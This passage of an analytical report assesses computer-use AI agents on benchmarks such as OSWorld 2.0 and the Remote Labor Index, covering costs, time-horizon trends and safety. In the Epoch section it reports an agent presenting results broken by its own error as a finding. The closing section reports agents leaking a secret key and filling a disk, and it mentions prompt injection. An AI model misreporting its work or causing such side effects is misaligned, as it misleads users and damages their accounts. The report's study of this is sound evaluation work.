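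Less evidence supports checks during the work. The Huawei harness returns a new picture of the window after each click or keystroke and reports whether the action reached it. Without these checks, the agent failed two more of 49 tasks, but the team couldn't trace either failure to a missing check. Without the preparation before the first action, it failed three more of 50. In two of those cases, the agent didn't know a convention, such as which folder "the current directory" meant. A note explaining the convention helped more than inspecting the machine would have.

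### Asking the user

Checking doesn't help when the information an agent needs isn't on the machine. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a student needs a form for a US visa, and the program costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 filled in nine questionnaires and then noticed that the student's bank certificate showed only $12,000. At step 283, it stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. The replacement was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, so the agent asked about that too. Weaker agents submitted the application without the evidence.

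Nobody has run the same agent with and without the option to ask questions to measure how much asking helps. The harness from Yang and colleagues never asks questions, and it completed none of the six tasks that call for one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed one of the six, so the comparison shows very little.

The result may also depend on who answers. The benchmark usually has Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the user, and in a validation test people judged all its answers to be reasonable. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments, Qwen3.7-Plus did the work, played the user and acted as the judge. A model may get useful answers more easily from a copy of itself than from a person.

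Questions take up the user's time, so an agent that asked about everything would save little work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, when used in Codex, can send a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for this behaviour.

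### Results since September 2026

The detailed analyses cover models that newer ones have since outperformed, so some of the failures have probably become rarer. On the same offline set of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra missed about a fifth fewer points than Sol and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

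Steel.dev also lists Sai, an agent from Simular, which helped create the benchmark. Simular measured Sai's partial score at 73.0%, though the agent completed only 28.25% of the tasks. Sai must therefore have earned about 62% of the marks, on average, on the tasks it didn't finish. The same calculation gives 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 43% for the older Opus 4.8. The test conditions differ, but the newer agents seem to get much closer to the end of the jobs they fail.

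It is less clear whether agents can now finish the longest jobs. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, or 45 tasks, and 46 tasks took less than 90 minutes in the original timings, so it could have reached its score without finishing anything longer. That is unlikely, since weaker models finished some two-hour tasks, but confirming it would require results broken down by task length.

On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional jobs, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. *OSWorld 2.0* reported in June that graphical software was the main tool in only about a third of the exam's public tasks, so most of the failures probably have little to do with operating a screen.

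## How much paid work can agents finish, and at what cost?

In July 2026, the best agent matched a paid professional on about one in six freelance projects. In November, six leading models attempted real tasks from a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. A failed attempt still costs money, and someone has to notice that it failed. On the long desktop jobs of *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent at June's prices would usually have cost more than it saved.

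### Freelance projects judged by people

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a test that the research organisation built with Scale Labs. The test uses 240 real commissions, mostly from online freelance platforms, that professionals completed in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good.

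This is a demanding standard, because some clients would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported the first results in October 2025. The best agent, Manus, reached 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Rates have risen quickly since then:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
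| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

If the projects are a fair sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 12% to 21%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, which could be chance. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after these results, so the best agents can probably already finish more than 15.8%.

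For the July tests, the Center ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. It gave both harnesses a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. The agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Each agent could work on a project for up to 24 hours and spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

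A second agent, the critic, acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that the critic improved results, so better models don't account for the whole rise since October. It gives no score for Opus 4.6 in the new set-up, so it's unclear how much the set-up contributed. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because both used the same harness.

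In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a narrow oval with pointed ends) instead of the original rectangular emerald-cut one. The agent gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and must deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded shape, and on close inspection the design looked unprofessional. The Center doesn't consider this ring, or Fable 5's work on two other published examples, good enough to accept as finished.

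### Why an AI judge was too generous

Comparing hundreds of such deliverables by hand is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge them. It opens both versions of a project in the relevant programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The Center tuned the judge on four earlier agents by adjusting a single threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of their work, in line with the human evaluators' 3.3%. Because the tuning produced that agreement, the real test was on two models that weren't used in it.

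| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can help researchers compare two models, but an employer can't use it to estimate how much work either one would finish.

According to the Center, this is because judging a project takes the same software skills as doing it. In another project, a client supplies an old floor plan, site photos and measurements, and asks for new plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the model in a 3D program and look at it from several sides.

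This explanation is plausible, but the Center didn't test it separately. The threshold may also contribute to the problem. Among weak agents, work that looks polished may usually be good, so a judge can get the overall rate right by rewarding polish. Newer models produce more work that looks polished but has serious faults. The two explanations are compatible, since a judge that can't inspect the model must rely on the picture alone.

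The critic that reviews work before delivery may miss the same faults, so a person has to make the final check.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of jobs. It has 1,490 tasks, according to the Russian news report *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), and covers more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

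Agents can use commands, code, web search and APIs as well as the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, so an agent could fail all of these and still score up to 66% on the public set.

In June, Antipov reported that the leading models completed about a quarter of the tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gave the same figure in July. In September, OpenAI listed 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores probably come from different conditions, so the increase may not mean that agents more than doubled their share of finished work in three months.

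Claude Fable 5 is one reason to think so. It is among the models tagged in Antipov's article, and OpenAI lists it at 48.7%. If it was one of the leaders that managed about a quarter in June, most of the apparent rise must have come from changes to the tasks, scoring or harness rather than from better models.

Later scores support the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra has a pass rate of 47.5% on version 1.1 of the exam, well below the 59.3% OpenAI reports for the older GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. OpenAI's table doesn't give a version number for the exam, so its figure can't safely be compared with either the June results or those from version 1.1.

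Comparisons within OpenAI's table are safer:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's September table |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% |

Astra scored 5.7 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a clear improvement but far smaller than a rise from a quarter to 59%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to how the exam covers the economy. They say benchmarks of this kind choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, so a test of the best models should focus on those. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law.

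Their approach suits someone who wants to know where the most expensive models are worth buying. Broad coverage is more useful for estimating how much paid work agents could do overall. But even a broad test can't measure that amount directly, because its score may give a rare task the same weight as one that is common in the economy.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested more directly whether agents could do its employees' jobs. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly, having agents attempt them and repeating the test as models improve. Anson Ho, the first researcher to try this, found that AI failed all the tasks.

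The larger trial, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five kinds of work: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research. The models each had their own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

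In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), agents' work had to meet the same list of requirements as Epoch employees' work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the agents may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

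Hong and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In the first, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. In the second, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic with many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it put so much information into one chart that the message was hard to see.

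Both agents operated their software successfully but still produced unusable work. Astra ran its experiment but misinterpreted the results, and Fable 5.1 made a chart but misjudged what a reader needed from it. The broader results fit this pattern, since the leading models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on open-ended work. Models with openly available weights struggled even with well-defined tasks. Two examples can't show how often agents failed because of trouble operating software.

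Epoch repeated the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI ability.

The trial understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks are the ones agents still fail, so agents could take over several more parts of the job without any model passing the whole trial. The trial is also small and covers a single employer. A company with more routine work might be able to hand more over to agents.

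### Where the time goes

Early computer-use agents were slow as well as unreliable. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, using GPT-4.1, on 37 tasks from the original OSWorld. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. The paper also reports that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds.

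Planning the next step and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of this time, depending on the program. Very little went on using the mouse and keyboard. In the word processor LibreOffice Writer, planning took 51.5% of the time, reflection 39.6%, finding positions on the screen 3.1% and carrying out the actions 1.7%.

Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the whole history to the model each time. If step 1 involves reading one screenshot, step 2 two screenshots and so on, a 50-step task involves reading

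1 + 2 + … + 50 = 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 screenshots

even though only 50 of them are new. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading, unless the harness discards old screenshots or the model's provider stores work it has already done.

Agents also took unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote an efficient sequence of steps for each of the 369 tasks and compared 16 agents against these sequences. The leading agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the study's strictest measure of efficiency.

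These results are now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. Little more than a year earlier, agents were taking 40 minutes to make a small settings change.

These figures don't show that Astra finishes the work in less than half the time, because the 40 minutes come from a simulation of response times on the tasks that work offline, while the 96 minutes cover the whole benchmark. Many of Astra's attempts also left work undone. Still, the user can do something else while the agent works. OpenAI also sells a faster mode that is up to twice as fast and costs twice as much.

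Some of the waiting comes from the harness, which paused for three seconds after each action in the benchmark's June tests to let the screen update. If each of Claude Opus 4.8's 482 tool calls per task had triggered a pause, the pauses would have taken 24 minutes.

### The price of a finished job

*OSWorld 2.0* reports an average cost per attempt of about $72 for Opus 4.8 and $25 for GPT-5.5. Both cost roughly 15 to 17 cents per tool call, so GPT-5.5 was cheaper mainly because it made about a third as many calls.

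Most attempts failed, so the cost of a finished job is much higher than the cost of an attempt. It also includes the time someone spends checking. If an attempt costs c, checking it takes v hours, the checker's time costs w per hour, and a share p of attempts succeed, then on average

cost per finished job = (c + v × w) / p

The last column below assumes that checking takes 15 minutes and that the checker's time costs an employer $50 an hour. Both numbers are only illustrations.

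| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per finished job | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $412 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $253 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $292 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 8.3% | $269 | $419 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $324 |

MiniMax M3 is cheap only if the cost of checking its work is left out. It fails about 21 times for every success, and each failure takes as long to check as a success. A skilled person paid the same $50 an hour would do a 96-minute job for $80, which is less than any of these models costs once checking is included.

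The models ran at their highest thinking settings (except MiniMax M3, which has only one), so a user could spend less at a lower setting. But the last few percentage points of tasks completed are expensive. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completes about 14% of the tasks using 37,000 output tokens per task, and each additional percentage point takes roughly 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task.

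The Remote Labor Index publishes spending limits instead of average costs, so it gives only a maximum cost per success. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project and succeeded on 38 of 240 projects, which comes to at most $947 per success. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50 per project, which comes to at most $600 per success. Neither figure includes the cost of paying people to judge the work.

### When does delegating save money?

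In practice, an employer wouldn't keep running an agent until it succeeded, partly because agents often fail the same task repeatedly. A more realistic arrangement is to let the agent try once, check the result and have a person do the job if the agent failed. If the job takes a person T hours, using the agent saves on average

p × T − v hours

of human time. The agent is worth using if that time is worth more than the attempt costs.

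If a task takes a person 96 minutes (T) and checking the agent's work takes 15 (v), GPT-5.5 saves 12.5 minutes of work before checking, so using it would lose 2.5 minutes per attempt even if it were free. Opus 4.8 saves just under five minutes after checking, which is worth about $4 at $50 an hour, but each attempt costs $72.

Newer models come much closer to saving more money than they cost. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks on a repaired version of the benchmark. At that rate, an agent saves 25 minutes per job, worth about $21 at $50 an hour or $83 at $200 an hour. It saves money overall if an attempt costs less than that.

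These calculations count all failed work as useless, which makes agents look worse than they are. If an agent has filled in most of an expense claim correctly, a person may finish it in a few minutes. But agents tend to finish shorter jobs, which save less time, and the calculations assume they finish long jobs just as often. They also leave out the cost of unnoticed mistakes, which for a payment or a legal filing could exceed everything else.

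According to an Epoch AI report cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology. Even so, Kan and colleagues wrote in November that Fable 5.2 isn't worth paying for on many tasks.

On short office tasks, an employer would save more by making the results quicker to check than by finding a cheaper model. GPT-6.1 Terra costs only 17 cents per attempt on these tasks, while two minutes of checking by a person at $50 an hour costs $1.67. Switching to a cheaper model wouldn't reduce the cost of checking.

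## How fast is the ability improving?

The best score on short desktop tasks rose from 12% in April 2024 to 90% in July 2026. Scores on that test are now too close to the maximum to show how fast models are improving. Another measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete. METR's estimates imply that for computer use this was about two minutes in early 2025 and was doubling roughly every four months. If that pace had continued, it would now be more than an hour. Results on longer jobs are broadly consistent with this, but they also suggest that a job's length doesn't reliably predict whether an agent can finish it.

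### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

The best model in Xie and colleagues' first tests scored 12.24%. Anthropic released its computer-use feature later in 2024, and by the end of the year the record was 24.5%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* OpenAI's Operator followed in early 2025. That spring, Epoch AI listed ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 in first place with 42.5%. The autumn scores below come from *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review of earlier forecasts. The March 2026 score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and the June score comes from Anthropic's system card, as R&D World reported it. The last two scores come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard.

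| Date | System | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the first tests | 12.2% |
| December 2024 | Best agent | 24.5% |
| Spring 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, choosing among ten attempts | 70% |
| December 2025 | Best agent | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
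| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, without a framework | 86.0% |

The first three scores come from the original benchmark and the rest from the repaired version, so the repairs may explain part of the rise during 2025.

OpenAI presented GPT-5.4 as surpassing human performance, which the company put at 72.4%. The record had already passed that figure in December, but only by 0.2 percentage points, or less than one task.

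A single company's scores can make progress look faster than it was. GPT-5.4 scored almost 28 points higher than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.2, which had scored 47.3%. Most of that gain was OpenAI catching up with other developers, since the best score from any developer rose by only 2.4 points between December and March.

The record score, including frameworks, rose by 48 points during 2025 and by almost 18 in the first seven months of 2026. Gains have to shrink as a score nears its ceiling, even if the models keep improving at the same pace, so this may not be a real slowdown. Epoch AI says that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Because the tasks are also short, a model that could do a full day's work would score about the same as one that could do half an hour's.

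### METR's comparison across fields

A time horizon has no such ceiling if the test includes long enough tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. METR had previously measured horizons only on software and research tasks.

The method starts with how long each task takes people. For OSWorld, METR divided the times in the original paper by 0.7236, the share of tasks that the students got right. The result is the expected total time spent on a task if new people kept trying it until one succeeded. The adjustment raises the median from 112 seconds to about 155.

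METR then assumes that an agent's chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how strongly task length affects success. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Doubling the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β.

METR can estimate both h and β when it has results for individual tasks, but OSWorld's leaderboard gave only overall scores. METR therefore set β to 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, which means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the h that would produce each agent's score.

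METR tested this shortcut on its software tasks, for which it also had full results. The two methods always agreed within a factor of two, and usually within 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose difficulty rises much more steeply with length. It gave OpenAI's o4-mini a far longer horizon there than the detailed results supported.

As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own software tasks, the horizon was about 100 minutes and was doubling about every four months. The horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter, or about two minutes. Elsewhere in the same comparison, METR gives a range of 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly one to two and a half minutes.

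Computer use was improving at a similar rate to other fields but was about two years behind them. Self-driving improved more slowly. The distance that Tesla's software covered between human interventions took around 20 months to double.

METR suggested that poor tools might explain the short horizon. Xie and colleagues had found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts. But agents on WebArena were also far behind, even though they could read a page's underlying text, so METR doubted that inaccurate clicking was the whole explanation. The shortage of recordings and practice tasks probably contributed too.

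METR calls the estimate for computer use highly uncertain, because OSWorld was the only computer-use benchmark in the comparison and had no results broken down by task length.

METR's later measurements cover software only. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and again found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. A commentary, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, puts it at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

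In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction about software horizons already looked too low by early March. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. For other fields, METR still refers readers to the July 2025 comparison.

### How a high score hides progress

METR's curve shows why steady improvement looks like a slowdown on OSWorld. The table gives the chance of success on a two-minute task, with β set to 0.6.

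| Time horizon | Success on a two-minute task |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 4 minutes | 65% |
| 8 minutes | 77% |
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 95% |

The first doubling adds 15 percentage points and the last adds fewer than four, although both represent the same relative improvement.

When scores are near the maximum, small errors in the benchmark also have a large effect on the estimated horizon. If every OSWorld task took two minutes and had a correct grader, Fable 5's 86% would imply a horizon of about 16 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible to pass, the same 86% would be 96% of the achievable score, and the horizon would be nearly 70 minutes. We can't tell from OSWorld-Verified which estimate is closer to the truth.

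### From two minutes to an hour

Extending METR's trend gives a rough idea of where computer use should be by now. This is an illustration, not a measurement. Starting from two minutes in March 2025 and doubling every four months, the horizon after m months is

h = 2 × 2^(m/4) minutes

That gives about 27 minutes in June 2026, after 15 months, and about 76 minutes in December, after 21. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

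| Doubling time | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 minutes | 256 minutes |
| 4 months | 27 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 6 months | 11 minutes | 23 minutes |

Starting from one minute instead of two would halve every figure.

On the long jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents scored well below what the extrapolation predicts. According to METR's curve, an agent with a 27-minute horizon should complete at least 39% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. In June, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20%. However, neither was the best model available, and there were only 25 such tasks. The benchmark's designers also chose tasks with known difficulties, and the completion measure is strict because it gives no partial credit.

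The result is more favourable when based on overall completion rates. The next table applies METR's shortcut to those rates, treating every task as if it took the median time of 96 minutes. The middle row comes from a run by Snorkel AI, which Steel.dev lists as a co-author of the benchmark.

| Model | Date | Tasks completed | Implied horizon | Extrapolated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 20 minutes | 27 minutes |
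| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI's run | July 2026 | 31.4% | 39 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, repaired tasks | September 2026 | 41.7% | 65 minutes | 45 minutes |

By this measure, computer use has kept up with the trend or moved slightly ahead of it. But the implied horizon more than triples in three months, and some of that increase must come from repairing the tasks. Fable 5, available in June, completed 36.1% of the same repaired tasks, which implies a horizon of about 50 minutes. An increase from 50 to 65 minutes in three months would mean the horizon doubles every seven or eight months. That comparison is fairer but involves only two models from one company.

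The two checks disagree because success on *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't follow the assumed curve as tasks get longer. If the shortest tasks average half an hour, GPT-5.5's modest drop from 24% on those to 17% on two-hour tasks gives a β of about 0.24. METR considers task length too weak a predictor of success to be useful when most models have a β below 0.25. GPT-5.5's success fell faster on longer tasks, but each group has only about 20 tasks, so the curve's true shape is uncertain.

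GPT-5.5 also failed to reach 50% in any group. Its horizon on this benchmark is therefore shorter than most of the tasks, and calculating it requires extending the curve beyond the data. METR acknowledges that many of its own estimates have the same weakness.

The newest scores come from a revised test, OSWorld 2.1. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported these partial scores on the tasks that work offline:

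| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Fable 5.2 missed about a third fewer points than Fable 5.1, which came out in September. These scores can't be added to the OSWorld 2.0 series, because GPT-6 Astra had scored only 72.6% on that version's offline tasks. Anthropic's table gives no completion rates, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 finished more tasks or got further in the ones it didn't finish. Partial scores are now close enough to 100% that further progress is harder to see.

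### When task length predicts success

The Remote Labor Index, which is built from real freelance projects, is the clearest evidence against using time horizons for varied work. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken to complete them, then compared the agents' success rates across the groups. Success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

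With a β of 0.6, the odds of success should be about seven times lower on a project that takes ten times as long. A difference that large should be noticeable even though the best agent succeeded on only 38 of the 240 projects. The Center concluded that the time-horizon model fits the data poorly.

For example, the Center says that transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, but agents still can't do either. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, while current models finish some of that work in minutes. The Center says this pattern may change as models improve. For now, it uses the automation rate as its main measure.

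That rate has also risen quickly. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The same two models are less than six points apart on OSWorld 2.1, but that test is near its ceiling and can miss large improvements. The index's projects test much more than operating a screen, so the larger gain doesn't mean that computer use itself improved that much.

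METR and the Center agree that a time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This tends to hold when a longer task has more steps that depend on one another, as when fixing one bug in a program reveals the next. It fails when a task takes longer but has no more steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it.

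A horizon measured in one field can badly mislead in another. According to Epoch AI, the same kind of analysis would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, even though they could only play chess.

Some office tasks repeat one short step, while in others the later steps depend on earlier ones. Copying 500 addresses from one program to another might take a person all day, but METR wouldn't count it as a long task, just as it counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks. In an expense claim, a wrong account code or a missed email affects what the agent should enter later. A horizon measured on expense claims would therefore be of little use for predicting how well an agent copies addresses.

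Even where the measure works, it describes only average performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks it always succeeds on can rely on it for those.

Most users also want an agent to succeed more than half the time. Epoch AI points out that for software, a one-hour horizon at 50% success fell to about 15 minutes at 80%. If the same curve applies, the 76-minute horizon extrapolated for December 2026 would be 15 minutes at 80% success and two and a half minutes at 95%.

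### How the forecasts turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by that August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, and Agent S3 scored 70% a few days later. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that the scenario was "essentially right" about agents' abilities, though they arrived about a month later than predicted.

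Critics replied that the scenario came out only about four months before August, so even a month's delay meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. They also objected that the forecast was for the original OSWorld, while the autumn scores came from the repaired version. Both objections are fair, though they concern a gap of weeks.

The scenario also had unreleased models scoring 80% in December 2025, but public results can't show whether any did. Yutori reports that a specialised model passed 80% on the official leaderboard in April 2026.

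Scores on the OSWorld benchmark rose more slowly than Epoch AI predicted. In spring 2025, when the record was 42.5%, Epoch AI expected OSWorld to be "close to saturated (>85%) by the end of the year". The record at the end of the year was 72.6%, and Fable 5 reached 85.0% about six months later.

A survey by AI Digest, by contrast, underestimated progress. Its 421 participants, asked when the record was 24.5%, gave a median forecast of 60% for the end of 2025. They were not especially sceptical about AI, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a community forecast of 72.3% in June 2025, which was almost exactly right, but only 11 people had contributed and they already knew the spring results.

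| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, for August 2025 | 65% | 62% in September, 70% in October |
| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI, for the end of 2025 | Over 85% | 72.6% |
| Metaculus, for the end of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% |

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that computer use would come slowly, giving the example of filing a small firm's taxes. This is a harder test than a benchmark, because someone has to be able to rely on the finished return. Patel has also said, in a remark quoted by Epoch AI, that models get "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but become useful only as fast as the sceptics expect.

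Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported that remark but raised one counterexample. Participants had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models more useful than forecasters had expected, although revenue doesn't measure how much of that usefulness came from computer use.

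Computer use improved quickly on short tasks. The record score on OSWorld tripled in 2025, and by December 2026 the best models made almost no mistakes in brief office jobs. Patel's tax example remains unsettled. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* involves some of the same work, and Opus 4.7 submitted it with errors in June. By September, the best published completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0* was still below half.

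## What must be safe before an agent works alone in real accounts?

An agent that works alone in someone's accounts must avoid damaging the accounts, ignore instructions that strangers leave on web pages and in files, and have permission to work there. In tests, the newest models do much better on the first two requirements than models from early 2026, though they still fail sometimes. Permission depends on users, employers and websites, and a website may refuse an agent even if it makes no mistakes.

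Mistakes in real accounts can be harder to correct than a misread page during a search. An agent can't take back a salary list it emailed to the wrong customer, and it may not be able to reverse a payment to the wrong account. The agent also has the user's permissions. In a browser where the user is already logged in, the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's. An agent asked only to find one invoice in a mailbox can usually also delete messages or send new ones.

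### Damage without an attacker

Final-state grading can miss such damage because it checks for the result the user wanted. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore adds eight kinds of checks for side effects to some of its tasks. Four cover leaked passwords and keys, an overfull disk, damaged documents and programs left running. The other four cover weakened security settings, such as new administrator rights.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and publish the code on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The designers had planted fake credentials in the files. At step 36 the agent displayed a file of credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. At step 56 it read a script that contained a secret key for an online service. At step 391 it saw the script in the published project and took its presence there as a sign of success. The run got full marks for the task but failed the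 side-effect check. If the key had been real, deleting the file afterwards would not have been enough, because someone might already have copied it.

Another agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which can crash a computer.

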